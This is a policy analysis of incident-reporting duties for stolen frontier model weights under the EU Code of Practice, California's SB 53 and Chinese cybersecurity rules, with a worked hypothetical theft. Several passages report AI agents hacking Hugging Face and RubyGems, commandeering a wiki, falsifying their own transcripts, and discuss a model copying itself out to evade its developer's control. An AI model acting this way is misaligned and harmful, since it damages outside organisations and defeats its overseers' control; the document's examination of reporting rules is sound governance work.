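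The Commission published a form for reporting serious incidents involving general-purpose models on 4 November 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*, the form's fields follow the information that the Code requires. The form helps a company file a report, but the company still has to decide whether it must file one. The chapter asks signatories to follow any guidance from the AI Office, so the office could resolve the question by publishing a page on it, but it does not appear to have done so.

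Companies' conduct in 2026 gives some idea of how they interpret the reporting duty, although none of the known cases involved stolen weights. OpenAI notified the AI Office after its models hacked Hugging Face in July. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this but may not require it for future incidents. In September, independent researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online software registry, in May. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed OpenAI had filed no formal report on that incident. OpenAI said that its agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and that it could not confirm any attempt to exploit a security flaw. Euractiv suggested that the company might be interpreting "serious incident" fairly narrowly.

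Accounts differ on whether OpenAI reported a third case, in which its agents took over a German-language wiki and used it as a message board. Hennis wrote that OpenAI had filed a serious incident report, even though nobody had died and no infrastructure had failed, and argued that companies have reasons to report more than the law requires. Ten days later, Euractiv reported that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Euractiv was questioning the Commission directly, so its account is probably more reliable. If so, there is little evidence yet that companies report incidents that have caused none of the harms listed in the Act.

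### Whom the Code binds

The Code binds only the companies that sign it. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed in 2025. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, the one that covers weights. Under that chapter, small and medium-sized companies can be exempted from some reporting commitments.

A company that does not sign still has every duty in Article 55. It must show the Commission that it complies by other adequate means, which need not include a five-day deadline or any mention of exfiltration. The two readings matter less here because only the Act's definition applies, and a theft without harm probably falls outside that definition.

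The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* states that adherence is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance with the Act. Breaking the Code does not prove a breach of the Act either, since the Commission fines companies for breaking the Act, not the Code. A signatory that kept quiet about a theft could no longer rely on the Code and would have to explain why its own approach to reporting was good enough.

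The Commission could not enforce any of this until 2 August 2026. Since then the AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and require access to them, order corrective measures, and have a model taken off the market, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026) in the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026) puts the unit that evaluates models at only 36 people. The Code's drafters had wanted 100 in the AI Office's safety unit.

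The office has used its powers mostly to request information. On 24 August it sent its first formal requests, which included extra questions on Article 55 for providers of models with systemic risk (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). In October the Commission disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their AI agents had hacked outside organizations. The office had decided that the documents the companies volunteered were insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), which summarizes a Euronews report. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those incidents (Constantin, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, 2026).

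These powers matter when nobody has reported a theft. If the AI Office hears a rumor of one, it can ask the company directly and can fine it for a misleading answer. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers, but it still has to learn of a possible theft before it can ask about it. Yicai reported that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post.

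### Securing the weights, and models whose weights are public

Commitment 6 of the chapter covers the protection of weights from theft, unauthorized access and unauthorized release. Signatories must name the attackers they intend to keep out, including at least insiders and "non-state external threats". The glossary describes an external threat of this kind as equivalent to about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with no existing access to the company. A foreign intelligence service could do much more, but a signatory has to plan for one only if it counts as an "expected" attacker, given what the company's models can do.

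An appendix lists specific protections for weights that the company has not released:

- a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company does not manage
- encryption in storage and in transit
- background checks on staff who could read or change the weights
- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out

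A company can substitute other measures if they achieve the same goals. The duty to report applies whether or not the company was at fault, so a signatory whose defenses fully met the Code would still have to report a theft by a state. The register and the alerts should also help the company establish when the theft happened.

A model is exempt from Commitment 6 if it is less capable than at least one model whose weights anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little from stealing something worse than what is free. The exemption covers more models each time someone releases a stronger open one. A company's security duties for a model also end once that model's weights are publicly available. The text does not require the company to release them itself, so if a thief posted a stolen model online, the developer would apparently no longer have to secure it, and weaker closed models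 might become exempt as well.

Commitment 9 has no equivalent exemption. Its wording would require a signatory to report the theft of a closed model even if a better one was free to download. If the signatory has itself released the model's weights, there is no secure storage to steal them from, so only harms the model leads to are reportable.

### The case for reporting the theft itself

The best argument for the European approach is that a theft happens at a particular time and the company that suffered it has the evidence. When the duty to report depends on the theft, the company has to report only what happened on its own servers, not what someone else later does with the stolen weights.

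Early reports also preserve evidence. The Code's drafters wrote that information about the events leading up to a serious incident is often dispersed and "may be lost, overwritten, or fragmented" by the time a company learns of it. They were arguing that companies should keep records in advance, but the point applies equally to a theft that goes unreported until somebody is hurt a year later.

The AI Office could also compare the incident report with the Model Report, which a signatory must submit by the time it releases a model. The Model Report contains the results of the signatory's safety tests and a description of its security. It compares the model's risks with safeguards in place to its risks when testers have drawn out everything it can do, which is close to what a thief gets after removing the safeguards. If the incident report names the model, the office could therefore judge within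 days roughly how dangerous the stolen copy is. This works much less well for an unreleased model, because the office may not have a Model Report on it yet.

The concern about too many reports, which helped persuade California to add its injury condition, has less force in Europe. If the drafters were right that the chapter would apply to 5 to 15 companies, a small office could manage even several notices a year from each. The AI Office could solve the clerical-error problem with a sentence of guidance excluding access that shows no sign of copying or ill intent.

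It is less certain what the office could do with a warning. It could order tests of what the stolen model can do, ask the company how to protect likely targets, and work with the national authorities that receive the report. If the model was good at finding flaws in a particular kind of software, the operators of that software would have some time to prepare. But the office cannot get the file back, and it is neither a police force nor an intelligence service. Other EU laws, including the NIS2 Directive, the GDPR and the Cyber Resilience Act, may require notices to other authorities, but those authorities would not have the Model Report.

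Under this approach, a company is also asked to tell its regulator about a failure that the regulator could punish. A theft is fairly good evidence that the company did not provide the "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" that Article 55 requires. The Code states that a report "is not an admission of wrongdoing", but the AI Office can still investigate what the report describes. A company whose lawyers favored the harm-based reading would have a respectable legal argument, and a financial reason, for not reporting the theft.

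## The Chinese position: the theft is graded by the data lost and the damage done

China has no rule that singles out the theft of model weights, so a company whose weights were stolen would have to follow the general rules on cybersecurity and data incidents. It would grade the theft, mainly by what data it lost and how much damage followed, and report it to the internet regulator only if the grade was high enough. The theft could reach that grade in several ways, but each depends on a judgment that no Chinese authority seems to have made publicly.

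### What the AI-specific rules cover

China regulates AI mostly through the services that people use. The Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, require providers to report illegal content and illegal use to the authorities. They do not require providers to report a stolen model, and they exempt companies that develop a model without offering it to the public in China. Lawmakers added an article on AI to the Cybersecurity Law in October 2025, but it creates no binding duties for developers, according to *AI Safety in China #23* (2025), a newsletter from the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI. The national standard for generative AI services, which CSET translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), deals mostly with training data and harmful output.

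The closest thing to an AI incident rule in China is a guide to emergency response for generative AI services, which the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, issued in September 2025. MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025) reports that the guide sorts incidents into ten categories and ranks them partly by the importance of the data and the size of the business loss. Concordia AI's examples of these incidents include data leaks, data poisoning and "model tampering", but not model theft. Copying weights would probably count as a data leak, and altering them in place would count as model tampering. The guide tells companies to notify regulators of significant incidents, but it is a recommendation. Because it is written for companies that run services, a developer whose stolen model was still unreleased could reasonably conclude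 that it did not apply.

TC260 also publishes the AI Safety Governance Framework with the national computer emergency response center, under the guidance of the CAC (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The first edition, from 2024, named theft of a model's parameters as a risk, mainly to intellectual property and trade secrets. Version 2.0, published in September 2025, added finer risk classes and principles for grading them, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* dates version 3.0 to September 2026. As a standards committee, TC260 can recommend precautions through the framework, but it cannot oblige a company to report anything. Chinese experts have also drafted AI laws, but these are still only proposals.

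### Who has to report, and what counts as an incident

The CAC issued the Incident Reporting Measures in September 2025. The Cybersecurity Law already required network operators to report incidents, and the Measures specify which ones, to whom and how fast. The CAC's explanation, reprinted in Huanqiu's *《国家网络安全事件报告管理办法》答记者问* (2025), mentions similar laws in the United States, the EU, Australia and India as models.

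The reporting duty applies to anyone who builds or operates a network in China or provides services through one, according to China Law Library's English translation, *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures*. The Measures set no minimum for computing power or revenue, so a university lab or a three-person startup has the same duty as Alibaba. China Briefing's *Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules in Effect November 1* (2025) notes that the duty also applies to foreign companies with networks in China. It does not apply to a US developer that has no network or service there.

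A Chinese developer may keep its weights abroad, which makes its duty to report a theft less clear. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026) found that Chinese companies still train their frontier models largely on advanced international chips, which they reach through offshore partners. If someone copied the weights from a partner's data center abroad, the developer would still be a network operator in China, and the Measures base the duty to report on who the operator is rather than where the incident happens. But the company could argue that the breached network was not one it operated in China.

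The Measures define an incident as an event that harms a network, an information system, or the data or business applications in it, and that has a negative impact on the country, society and the economy. The cause can be human action, an attack, a vulnerability, a defect in software or hardware, a natural disaster or something else. This definition is broad enough to cover a break-in, theft by an employee and an accidental leak. It also covers self-exfiltration by a model, because it does not require a culprit.

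### Whether a silent copy harms anything

A company might argue that copying a file is not an incident. The definition requires harm, and after a theft the original weights are still on the company's servers, unaltered and in use.

For data, the argument that only damage counts is weak. The annex that grades incidents repeatedly lists stolen data alongside altered or forged data, which it would have no reason to do if only damaged data counted. China's Cybersecurity Law treats confidentiality as part of network security, and a thief who copies data ends its confidentiality. CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* (2025), a law firm's note, describes hackers stealing and releasing a company's customer information as a typical incident.

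The hackers in that example published what they took, though, and the definition also requires a negative impact on the country, society and the economy. The impact of a copied model is hard to determine while nobody has used it. This is a stronger argument for a company than claiming that its data was unharmed. The regulator's best answer is that the annex grades many incidents by the *threat* they pose, so the impact need not yet include injury or damage.

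### The four grades

The annex has four grades, and companies must report an incident only if it belongs to one of the top three. Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025) translates it in full. These are the indicators most relevant to an AI company:

| Grade | Data lost or stolen | People whose personal information leaks | Direct economic loss | Complete outage of critical infrastructure |
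|---|---|---|---|---|
| Particularly major | Core or important data, with a particularly serious threat | 100 million or more | RMB 100 million or more | 6 hours |
| Major | Core or important data, with a serious threat | 10 million or more | RMB 20 million or more | 1 hour |
| Relatively large | Important data, with a significant threat | 1 million or more | RMB 5 million or more | 10 minutes |
| General (not reportable) | Anything less | Under 1 million | Under RMB 5 million | Under 10 minutes |

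An incident reaches a grade if it meets any one of the indicators. In the data column, the threat is to "national security and social stability". Each reportable grade also covers other incidents that pose a comparable threat to national security, social order, economic development and the public interest, or have a comparable impact.

No criterion in the table requires anyone to be injured. A company that lost the personal information of a million customers would have to report it even if no criminal ever used the data. But model weights are not personal information, and copying them does not interrupt a service, so the two clearest indicators do not apply. The theft would have to qualify as a loss of important or core data, as an economic loss, or under the open clause.

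### Whether weights are important data

China's Data Security Law of 2021 covers any record of information in electronic form, which includes model weights. It is harder to determine which class of data they belong to. The law grades data by its importance to the economy and society and by the harm that would follow if someone altered, leaked or illegally obtained it. The State Council's regulations on network data, *网络数据安全管理条例*, repeat this test. Important data is, roughly, data whose loss could directly endanger national security, the running of the economy, social stability or public health and safety. Core data is the more sensitive class and concerns national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's livelihoods and major public interests.

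GB/T 43697-2024, the national standard for classifying data, can be used to argue for or against treating model weights as important data. Its factors for identifying important data include whether the data affects China's scientific and technological strength or international competitiveness, and whether it relates to items under export control. The weights of one of the country's best models would seem to qualify. But under the same standard, data that affects only the organization holding it is generally not important data. A company would argue that its weights are a commercial asset and that losing them hurts only its shareholders.

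Regulators for each sector and region decide what counts as important data by drawing up catalogs, and companies identify and declare the important data they hold. Under the data security measures of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), for instance, a company files a list of its important and core data, and the local regulator reviews it. Those measures include AI among the fields that matter to national security, which is a reason to list a frontier model.

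A company that has listed its weights can hardly deny later that they are important data, but one that hasn't will answer that nobody told it to list them. Its lawyers would certainly cite the March 2024 rules on sending data abroad, which let companies treat data as not "important" unless a regulator has notified them otherwise or published a catalog that includes it. These rules give the company some support, although they cover exports, not thefts.

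A theft of important data is reportable only if it also poses at least a significant threat to "national security and social stability". Read literally, this requires a threat to both. A foreign intelligence service that quietly copies a model may threaten national security without obviously threatening social stability. I doubt a regulator would accept so narrow a reading, but the regulator sees the incident only after the company has graded it.

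The CAC's 2023 draft of the annex, *网络安全事件分级指南*, also listed "important sensitive information" alongside state secrets and important data. The final version dropped this vaguer category, which would have been easier to apply to weights.

### How much money the company lost

An incident is also reportable if it causes a direct economic loss of RMB 5 million (about $700,000), whatever class of data was lost. That threshold looks easy to meet. If the loss were counted as the cost of training, almost any theft of a frontier model would fall in the top grade, which starts at about $14 million.

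The company would reply that it spent that money anyway and still has the model. Losing customers to a cheaper copy would be a future and arguably indirect loss. On this view, the direct loss is only the cost of investigators, new equipment and repairs. Those costs might pass RMB 5 million after a serious break-in, but the company would not know that on the first day.

The annex does not define direct loss. One argument for a higher figure comes from criminal law. In 2020 China's top court and top prosecutors' office allowed courts to value a trade secret that was stolen but not yet used at a reasonable license fee. A license to a leading closed model would surely cost more than RMB 5 million. But that method is meant for criminal cases, and the CAC does not have to adopt it.

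### Whether the theft threatens national security

The open clause avoids both problems because it covers any incident that poses a relatively serious threat to national security, social order, economic development and the public interest. DLA Piper's *New stricter and 4 hour data breach reporting requirements for certain incidents* (2025) likewise treats the annex's examples as not exhaustive. The company again makes the first judgment, and the CAC can disagree later, when it may know much more about who took the model and why.

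The Chinese state seems increasingly to regard model technology as sensitive. China AI Dispatch's *The Silicon Curtain* relays a Reuters report that officials discussed making the leak or theft of proprietary AI technology an offense under the national security law. That would punish the thief but would not by itself oblige the victim to report. In October 2026 the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, according to AsiaOne. The draft does not cover theft, but if the government required a license to send a model abroad, a company would find it harder to call that model harmless to national security.

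A company's best counterargument is that Chinese developers give away models of similar quality. Moonshot AI, a Beijing startup, released the weights of its Kimi K3 model in July 2026, and independent evaluators ranked it third among all model families on several benchmarks, according to AKE's *China* (2026). A company could argue that if the government allowed that release, the theft of a weaker model doesn't threaten the country. The argument fails if the stolen model is clearly better than anything free to download, or if the company trained it for a government customer. If the incident involves state secrets, the Measures refer the company to separate secrecy rules.

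### The deadlines

An operator has to grade an incident as soon as it becomes aware of it. The time it then has depends on what kind of operator it is:

- operators of critical information infrastructure, such as power grids, have one hour to tell the department that oversees their sector and the police
- central government bodies have two hours to tell their own cyberspace office
- everyone else has four hours to tell the provincial cyberspace office

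The authorities notify companies whose systems they consider critical infrastructure. An AI developer would most likely have four hours to report the theft, compared with five days under the EU's Code. If the incident is major or particularly major, the provincial office has one more hour to tell the national CAC.

Few companies could explain a theft of weights within four hours, so the Measures allow a first report with only basic facts: the organization and systems involved, when and where the incident was discovered, its type and impact, and the company's response so far. The company must report the rest within 24 hours, including a preliminary analysis of the cause, the likely attackers, how they got in, the vulnerabilities they used and the further harm it expects. It must report important new findings immediately and submit a full review within 30 days after it has dealt with the incident.

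An operator that reports an incident late or hides it faces heavier penalties if serious harm results. The CAC can reduce or waive penalties for an operator that had taken reasonable precautions, limited the damage and reported on time. This gives a company whose weights have been stolen some reason to report the theft, an incentive the EU's Code does not offer as directly.

### The industry ministry's broader test

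MIIT's separate emergency plan for data incidents, *工业和信息化领域数据安全事件应急预案（试行）*, has been in force since November 2024, and its wording fits stolen weights better. It defines an incident as the alteration, destruction, leaking, illegal acquisition or illegal use of data that harms national security, the public interest, or the lawful rights of a person or organization. Copying the weights therefore counts even if nothing is altered or destroyed, and harm to the company's own rights is enough to meet the harm requirement.

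The ministry's data rules cover software and information technology companies, which probably includes most AI developers. A company that judges an incident to be relatively large or worse must report it to the local industry regulator immediately. The plan's financial threshold, RMB 50 million in direct losses, is higher than the CAC's. But illegal acquisition of even general data reaches the relatively large grade if it poses a relatively serious threat to national security, social order, the economy and the public interest. A company could therefore have to report a theft of model weights even if they were not classified as important data.

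The plan also requires a company to report immediately if it thinks an incident of this grade may happen. An intruder in the systems that hold the weights could be enough, even without proof of copying. The reporting form has a box for research and development data and a space for the number of gigabytes. For the two highest grades, the local regulator must telephone its superiors within 10 minutes and write to them within 30. The ministry can then bring in experts to trace the attack, and the regulators are supposed to publish warnings that concern the public.

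### Reports to the police

A theft by a person is usually also a crime, in which case the grades may not matter. 李, 黄 and 赵 (2026), lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, write in their guide *数据安全事件频发，企业如何防御？（下）* that a company must tell the local police within 24 hours if an incident involves a crime such as illegal intrusion into a computer system. They give no minimum loss or class of data for this duty.

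The Measures themselves tell operators to report suspected crimes to the police promptly. This instruction is in the article on reportable incidents, so it might apply only to them, but the 24-hour duty the lawyers describe does not seem to have that limit. If so, a company would have to report an outsider's break-in to the police within a day even if it graded the theft as general and told the CAC nothing. An accidental leak or a self-exfiltration would not obviously involve a crime. The police could also have trouble seeing why one copied file mattered more than another.

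### What a general rule gains

Chinese lawmakers did not need to foresee this kind of theft, because the same rules apply to a frontier developer, a cloud company and a small firm that holds a copy of someone else's model, whether a hacker, an employee or the model itself takes the weights. California's and Europe's rules cover only a few developers, and a partner that loses their weights may have no duty of its own to report the loss.

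The Measures also partly address the CalChamber coalition's objection about systems run by other companies. Operators must require their security and maintenance contractors, by contract or otherwise, to promptly report any incidents they find and to help with the operator's report. A developer that trains on rented computers could use such a clause to learn of a break-in that only its supplier had noticed.

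The main strength of the Chinese rules is that they require a report within hours and that a threat is enough to trigger one. Such an early report might let the authorities act while the thief is still moving the files. An EU signatory has five days to report, and the copy will be long gone by then.

### Where the rule falls short

The Chinese system depends on the company grading the theft correctly, quickly and against its own interest. Companies do not report incidents they grade as general, so nobody reviews them. The criteria are clear for outages and customer records, which companies can measure, but for weights they are as open to dispute as the test in California's vetoed SB 1047.

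Enforcement seems to follow the same priorities. The Shanghai cyberspace office's published cases for 2025 began with leaks caused by companies neglecting their security duties, according to 李 and colleagues, and the office penalized every company involved. Such penalties may discourage a company from reporting a theft that it can plausibly grade as minor. No Chinese company is known to have reported stolen weights, so it is uncertain how the CAC would treat such a case.

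A provincial cyberspace office may also not know what to do with the report. The report must cover the attack in detail but need not cover the stolen model's capabilities, which determine who is in danger. The CAC holds safety assessments for generative AI services that providers have registered before offering them to the public, but those assessments focus on illegal content, and an unreleased model might not have one.

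Many Chinese developers will soon publish the weights anyway. Tech Policy Press' *Will China Crack Down on Open Weight Models* explains that open release brings startups attention, investment and talent, and lets other people run models that the startups lack the chips to serve. For such a company, theft matters mostly in the weeks or months between training and release, because anyone can download the weights for free afterwards. Leaders of Chinese labs told Asia Society that they felt no government pressure to close their models.

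That could change. Chinese officials have been discussing limits on foreign access to the most advanced models since June 2026, including a proposal to keep the most capable future models in the country, according to Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China's AI Export Controls*. Beijing may also regulate open models in tiers by risk, according to Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models*. If the strongest models stay private, China will have more weights worth stealing, and regulators will have more reason to put them in a catalog of important data.

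## One theft followed through the three sets of rules

Take an invented company in San Francisco that trains frontier models and has signed the EU's Code of Practice. It has customers in California and Europe but no network or service in China. In 2027 someone steals the weights of a model that the company has not released and that it trained with more than 10^26 operations. Assume that the rules are still those of early December 2026. The events are:

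- 1 March: a hacker copies the weights.
- 10 April: the company discovers the theft.
- 30 June: criminals use the copy to attack a hospital's computers, and several patients suffer serious injuries.
- 5 July: the company learns that the attackers used its model.

The 40 days between the theft and its discovery are an assumption, and a real company might take far longer to notice. The five days between the attack and the link are probably optimistic. Arnold and Llerena (2026) report in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that when OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face in 2026, Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July and OpenAI said on 21 July that its models were responsible. OpenAI was running those models itself, whereas the invented company cannot see the criminals' computers.

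### The deadlines in Europe and California

Under the Code's five-day deadline, the AI Office should receive a first report by 15 April. The report can name the model and estimate when the copying happened, but the company has no victims to list yet. The company must then send an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident, with the first three due by 13 May, 10 June and 8 July. The office would have the first report and two updates before the attack on the hospital on 30 June. If the company treated the theft as resolved on 1 May, its final report would be due on the day of the attack.

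The attack triggers further European deadlines, counted from 5 July. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* gives the company until 10 July to report a cyberattack that its model led to, and until 20 July to report serious harm to health. If the attack also caused a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the company would have to report that by 7 July.

The company does not have to report the theft to Cal OES in April, May or June. The California Legislature's enacted *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it. The theft becomes a critical safety incident on 30 June, when patients are hurt, and the company learns of the injuries on 5 July. Its report is due by 20 July, 96 days after the European deadline and 141 days after the theft.

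The gap between the two deadlines is always ten days longer than the time between discovering the theft and discovering the link. Here the two discoveries are 86 days apart. If the company learned of the link only in December, the Californian reporting period would not start until then, and if it never learned of the link, the period would never start.

California's 24-hour rule could add an earlier deadline. Suppose the company also learns on 5 July that the gang is about to attack another hospital. The rule applies because the theft has already injured people, so the company must tell an appropriate authority by 6 July. In the codified text at Counsel Stack, that can be any law enforcement or public safety agency with jurisdiction, so the company might warn the police where the second hospital is. It would presumably still have to report to Cal OES by 20 July. If the company had learned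 on 10 April that the thief was planning the first attack, the rule would not have applied, because the theft had not yet injured anyone.

If the New York and Illinois laws cover the company, its 72 hours to report start on 5 July and end on 8 July, before its Californian deadline. The Californian public would wait longest, because Cal OES publishes only anonymized, aggregated information about the incidents it reviews, once a year. The theft would not appear there before the start of 2028.

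### How firm the European date is

The date of 15 April depends on the breach-based reading of the Code, which the Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models support. As Herbosch points out, the guidelines count "serious cybersecurity breaches related to the model or its physical infrastructure" as serious incidents, and give exfiltration of a model's parameters as an example. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission alone enforces these duties and has said it will base its enforcement on the guidelines. A company that did not report the theft because nobody had been hurt would be relying on a court to reject the Commission's reading.

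Companies that have not signed the Code, such as Meta, have no five-day deadline, but if the Commission's guidelines are right, they must report a stolen model "without undue delay".

Even on the harm-based reading, the EU deadline would fall before California's. The theft would become reportable in the EU once it had led to serious injuries, which the company would learn of on 5 July. The five-day deadline would then end on 10 July, ten days before the Californian one. If the theft led only to minor injuries, such as cuts and bruises, it might be reportable in California alone, because California counts any bodily injury while the Act requires serious harm to health.

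It is less certain whether the Act covers the stolen model, because the company has not released it. Herbosch explains that the Act applies to models on the EU market, and that it is doubtful whether it applies to models still in development or used only inside a company. Some lawyers think that the duties apply throughout development if the company means to offer the model in the EU, although the Commission can enforce them only after the launch. If so, a company that scrapped the model after the theft could argue that the duty never applied.

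The Code is broader. Its signatories promise to report serious incidents "along the entire model lifecycle", which includes development before release. The company has therefore promised to report such incidents even if the Act turns out not to require it.

California does not have this problem, because SB 53 defines a frontier model by the computing power used to train it, whether or not it has been released. But a frontier developer does not have to report the theft of a model below the computing threshold, however capable it is. The Institute for Law & AI, which published Herbosch's article, says public data does not show whether the internal model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face hack was above the threshold.

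### The same theft in China

The San Francisco company owes the Chinese authorities nothing on any of these dates. Suppose instead that the victim is a developer in Hangzhou, which discovers the theft at 9 a.m. on 10 April. There are three possible outcomes:

- If the company grades the theft as relatively large or worse, it must give the provincial cyberspace office the basic facts by 1 p.m. and the remaining details promptly afterwards.
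- If the authorities have also designated the company as critical infrastructure, it has until 10 a.m., and reports to the department that oversees its sector and to the police.
- If it grades the theft as general, it has no deadline under the Incident Reporting Measures.

On 5 July, a company that reported in April must immediately add the hospital attack to its report as an important new finding. A company that graded the theft as general would have to decide whether to regrade it, since it could hardly still claim that the theft posed no significant threat. Staying silent would also be riskier, because the heavier penalties for hiding an incident with severe consequences can fall on the responsible managers as well as the company, according to Zhong Lun's *China's New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Rules*, a law firm's guide. The company would probably report then, 86 days after finding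 the theft.

If the hospital were in China, it might have to report the attack. Zhong Lun lists disruption of medical care among the criteria for a relatively large incident, if it affects more than 100,000 people or over 30% of the population of a prefecture-level region. An attack on a single hospital might not reach either figure. The hospital's report would cover damage to its own systems, and the hospital probably wouldn't know which model the attackers had used.

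### Changing one fact at a time

The table gives the first deadline for each version of the case. The other dates are unchanged where they still make sense. An asterisk marks a result based on a disputed or untested reading. The Chinese column assumes a Chinese developer. "4 hours, 1 hour or none" refers to the three outcomes in Hangzhou, where the one-hour report goes to the sector's regulator and the police.

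| What happened | California: report to Cal OES | EU: report to the AI Office | China: report to the provincial cyberspace office |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hacker copied the weights | Critical safety incident once patients are hurt: 20 July | Serious cybersecurity breach: 15 April* | Data incident: 4 hours, 1 hour or none* |
| An employee copied them | Critical safety incident once patients are hurt: 20 July | Serious cybersecurity breach: 15 April* | Data incident: 4 hours, 1 hour or none* |
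| The model copied itself out | Deception of the developer: 25 April*; otherwise, 20 July | Self-exfiltration: 15 April* | Data incident: 4 hours, 1 hour or none* |
| An intruder had access, but nobody can prove copying | Critical safety incident only if the company can link it to the injuries: 20 July or none | Exfiltration, which includes access: 15 April* | Possible data incident: 4 hours, 1 hour or none* |
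| The developer had already published the weights | Not a critical safety incident: none* | Cyberattack: 10 July*; serious harm to health: 20 July | Not an incident: none |
| A hacker breached the developer's cloud host | Critical safety incident once patients are hurt: 20 July | Serious cybersecurity breach: 15 April* | Data incident for the host, and perhaps the developer: 4 hours, 1 hour or none* |
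| A rival distilled the model | Not a critical safety incident: none | Not an exfiltration: none* | Not a data incident: none |

If the thief is an employee, the dates stay the same. The company might tell the AI Office that no exfiltration took place, because an employee with permission to open the weights is not an "unauthorised actor". That argument would probably fail, because the Code lists exfiltration as only one example of a serious cybersecurity breach. In China, an employee with a valid login has not obviously broken into a computer system, so the 24-hour duty to tell the police is less clear, though taking a trade secret could still be a crime.

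Having the model itself as the thief matters most in California, because SB 53's deception clause requires no injury. Arnold and Llerena tested that clause against the Hugging Face hack and doubted that it applied, because it was unclear whether the models had deceived OpenAI or had simply used every available means to finish their task. Herbosch has since written that some of the agents falsified their own transcripts, which looks much more like deception. Arnold and Llerena thought the requirement of "materially increased catastrophic risk" was the hardest to meet, since the hack injured nobody and cost little.

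A model that copied itself out would probably come closer to meeting the clause. The act's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model evading its developer's control, and a copy outside the company could keep doing so. If the company concluded on 10 April that the clause applied, its report would be due by 25 April.

The 24-hour rule could then also apply, because the incident would already be a critical safety incident. If the escaped model posed an imminent risk of death, the company would have to warn an authority by 11 April, more than 11 weeks before the attack. For stolen weights, this is the only way the rule could produce a warning before the first injury. However, the clause excludes deception during an evaluation designed to elicit it. If the model escaped during a test of whether it would deceive its monitors to escape, the company might not have to report it under this clause,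 even though real weights had left.

In Europe, self-exfiltration fits the Code's wording better than an ordinary theft does, because the model's involvement clearly led to the breach. A company that did not want to report could still rely on the harm-based reading.

**Access without proof of copying.** California covers unauthorized access as well as exfiltration, but this makes little difference until someone is injured. To show that the access resulted in the patients' injuries, the company would normally have to show that the criminals had its model, which would also prove the copying. Under the Code, access is enough, and the company must report if it suspects with reasonable likelihood that its model was involved. A Chinese company would find the theft harder to grade because it could not confirm that it had lost data. If the industry ministry's emergency plan covered the company, it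 might still have to report a possible serious incident immediately.

**Weights that were already public.** Here the criminals download the weights from a public site, so there is no theft. The patients suffer the same injuries, but the company probably would not have to report anything to California, because nobody accessed the weights without authorization and the injuries fall short of the act's thresholds for catastrophe. Someone could argue that the company had lost control of the model, but that would be an odd description of a company that chose to give up control.

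The company would still report the hospital attack to the AI Office, because the Code also covers harm that a model leads to. It would have until 20 July to report the injuries, or until 10 July if the criminals' use of its model counted as a serious cyberattack that the model had led to. In this version, California would not learn of the attack from the company.

**A breach at the cloud host.** SB 53 and the Code both apply to the developer, whoever owns the computers, so its deadlines do not change if it hears of the breach from its cloud host on 10 April. If the host had noticed on 1 April, the nine days before it told the developer would not count toward those deadlines. The host itself has no duty to report under either set of rules unless it also develops models they cover. The Commission's reference to a model's "physical infrastructure" makes it harder to argue that a breach at a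 supplier does not count.

In China, the host would be a network operator with its own deadline of four hours, or one hour if it was critical infrastructure. It would report to the office in its own province, which might not be the developer's. But the host may not know what is in a customer's encrypted files, and it would struggle to grade the severity of losing a file it could not identify. The developer's contract should require the host to tell the developer about the breach promptly, but the developer could argue that the host was responsible for reporting the incident.

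**Distillation.** If a rival trains its own model on the original's answers, no file leaves the company, so the duties triggered by exfiltration do not apply. If criminals then used the rival's model to attack the hospital, someone could argue that the original had "indirectly" led to the injuries. The AI Office seems unlikely to go that far, because the attackers would be using a different model from a different developer.

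### Which regulator hears from which company

The European duty depends on where a company does business, not where it is headquartered. Kodama and Chen explain that the Act's safety requirements apply to any company that has trained a model deployed in the EU with at least 10^25 operations, unless the AI Office grants a waiver. This is why a European regulator could learn in April that a San Francisco company's weights had been stolen, while California did not learn of it until July.

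Something similar happened with the Hugging Face hack, although nobody stole any weights. According to Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, OpenAI reported the hack to the AI Office, but SB 53 did not cover it. Scott Wiener, who wrote the act, told the same outlet that this was a mistake. But Europe cannot count on hearing first, since OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident and, as Herbosch notes, has not said whether it told the AI Office about a June 2026 breach of an Australian government health portal.

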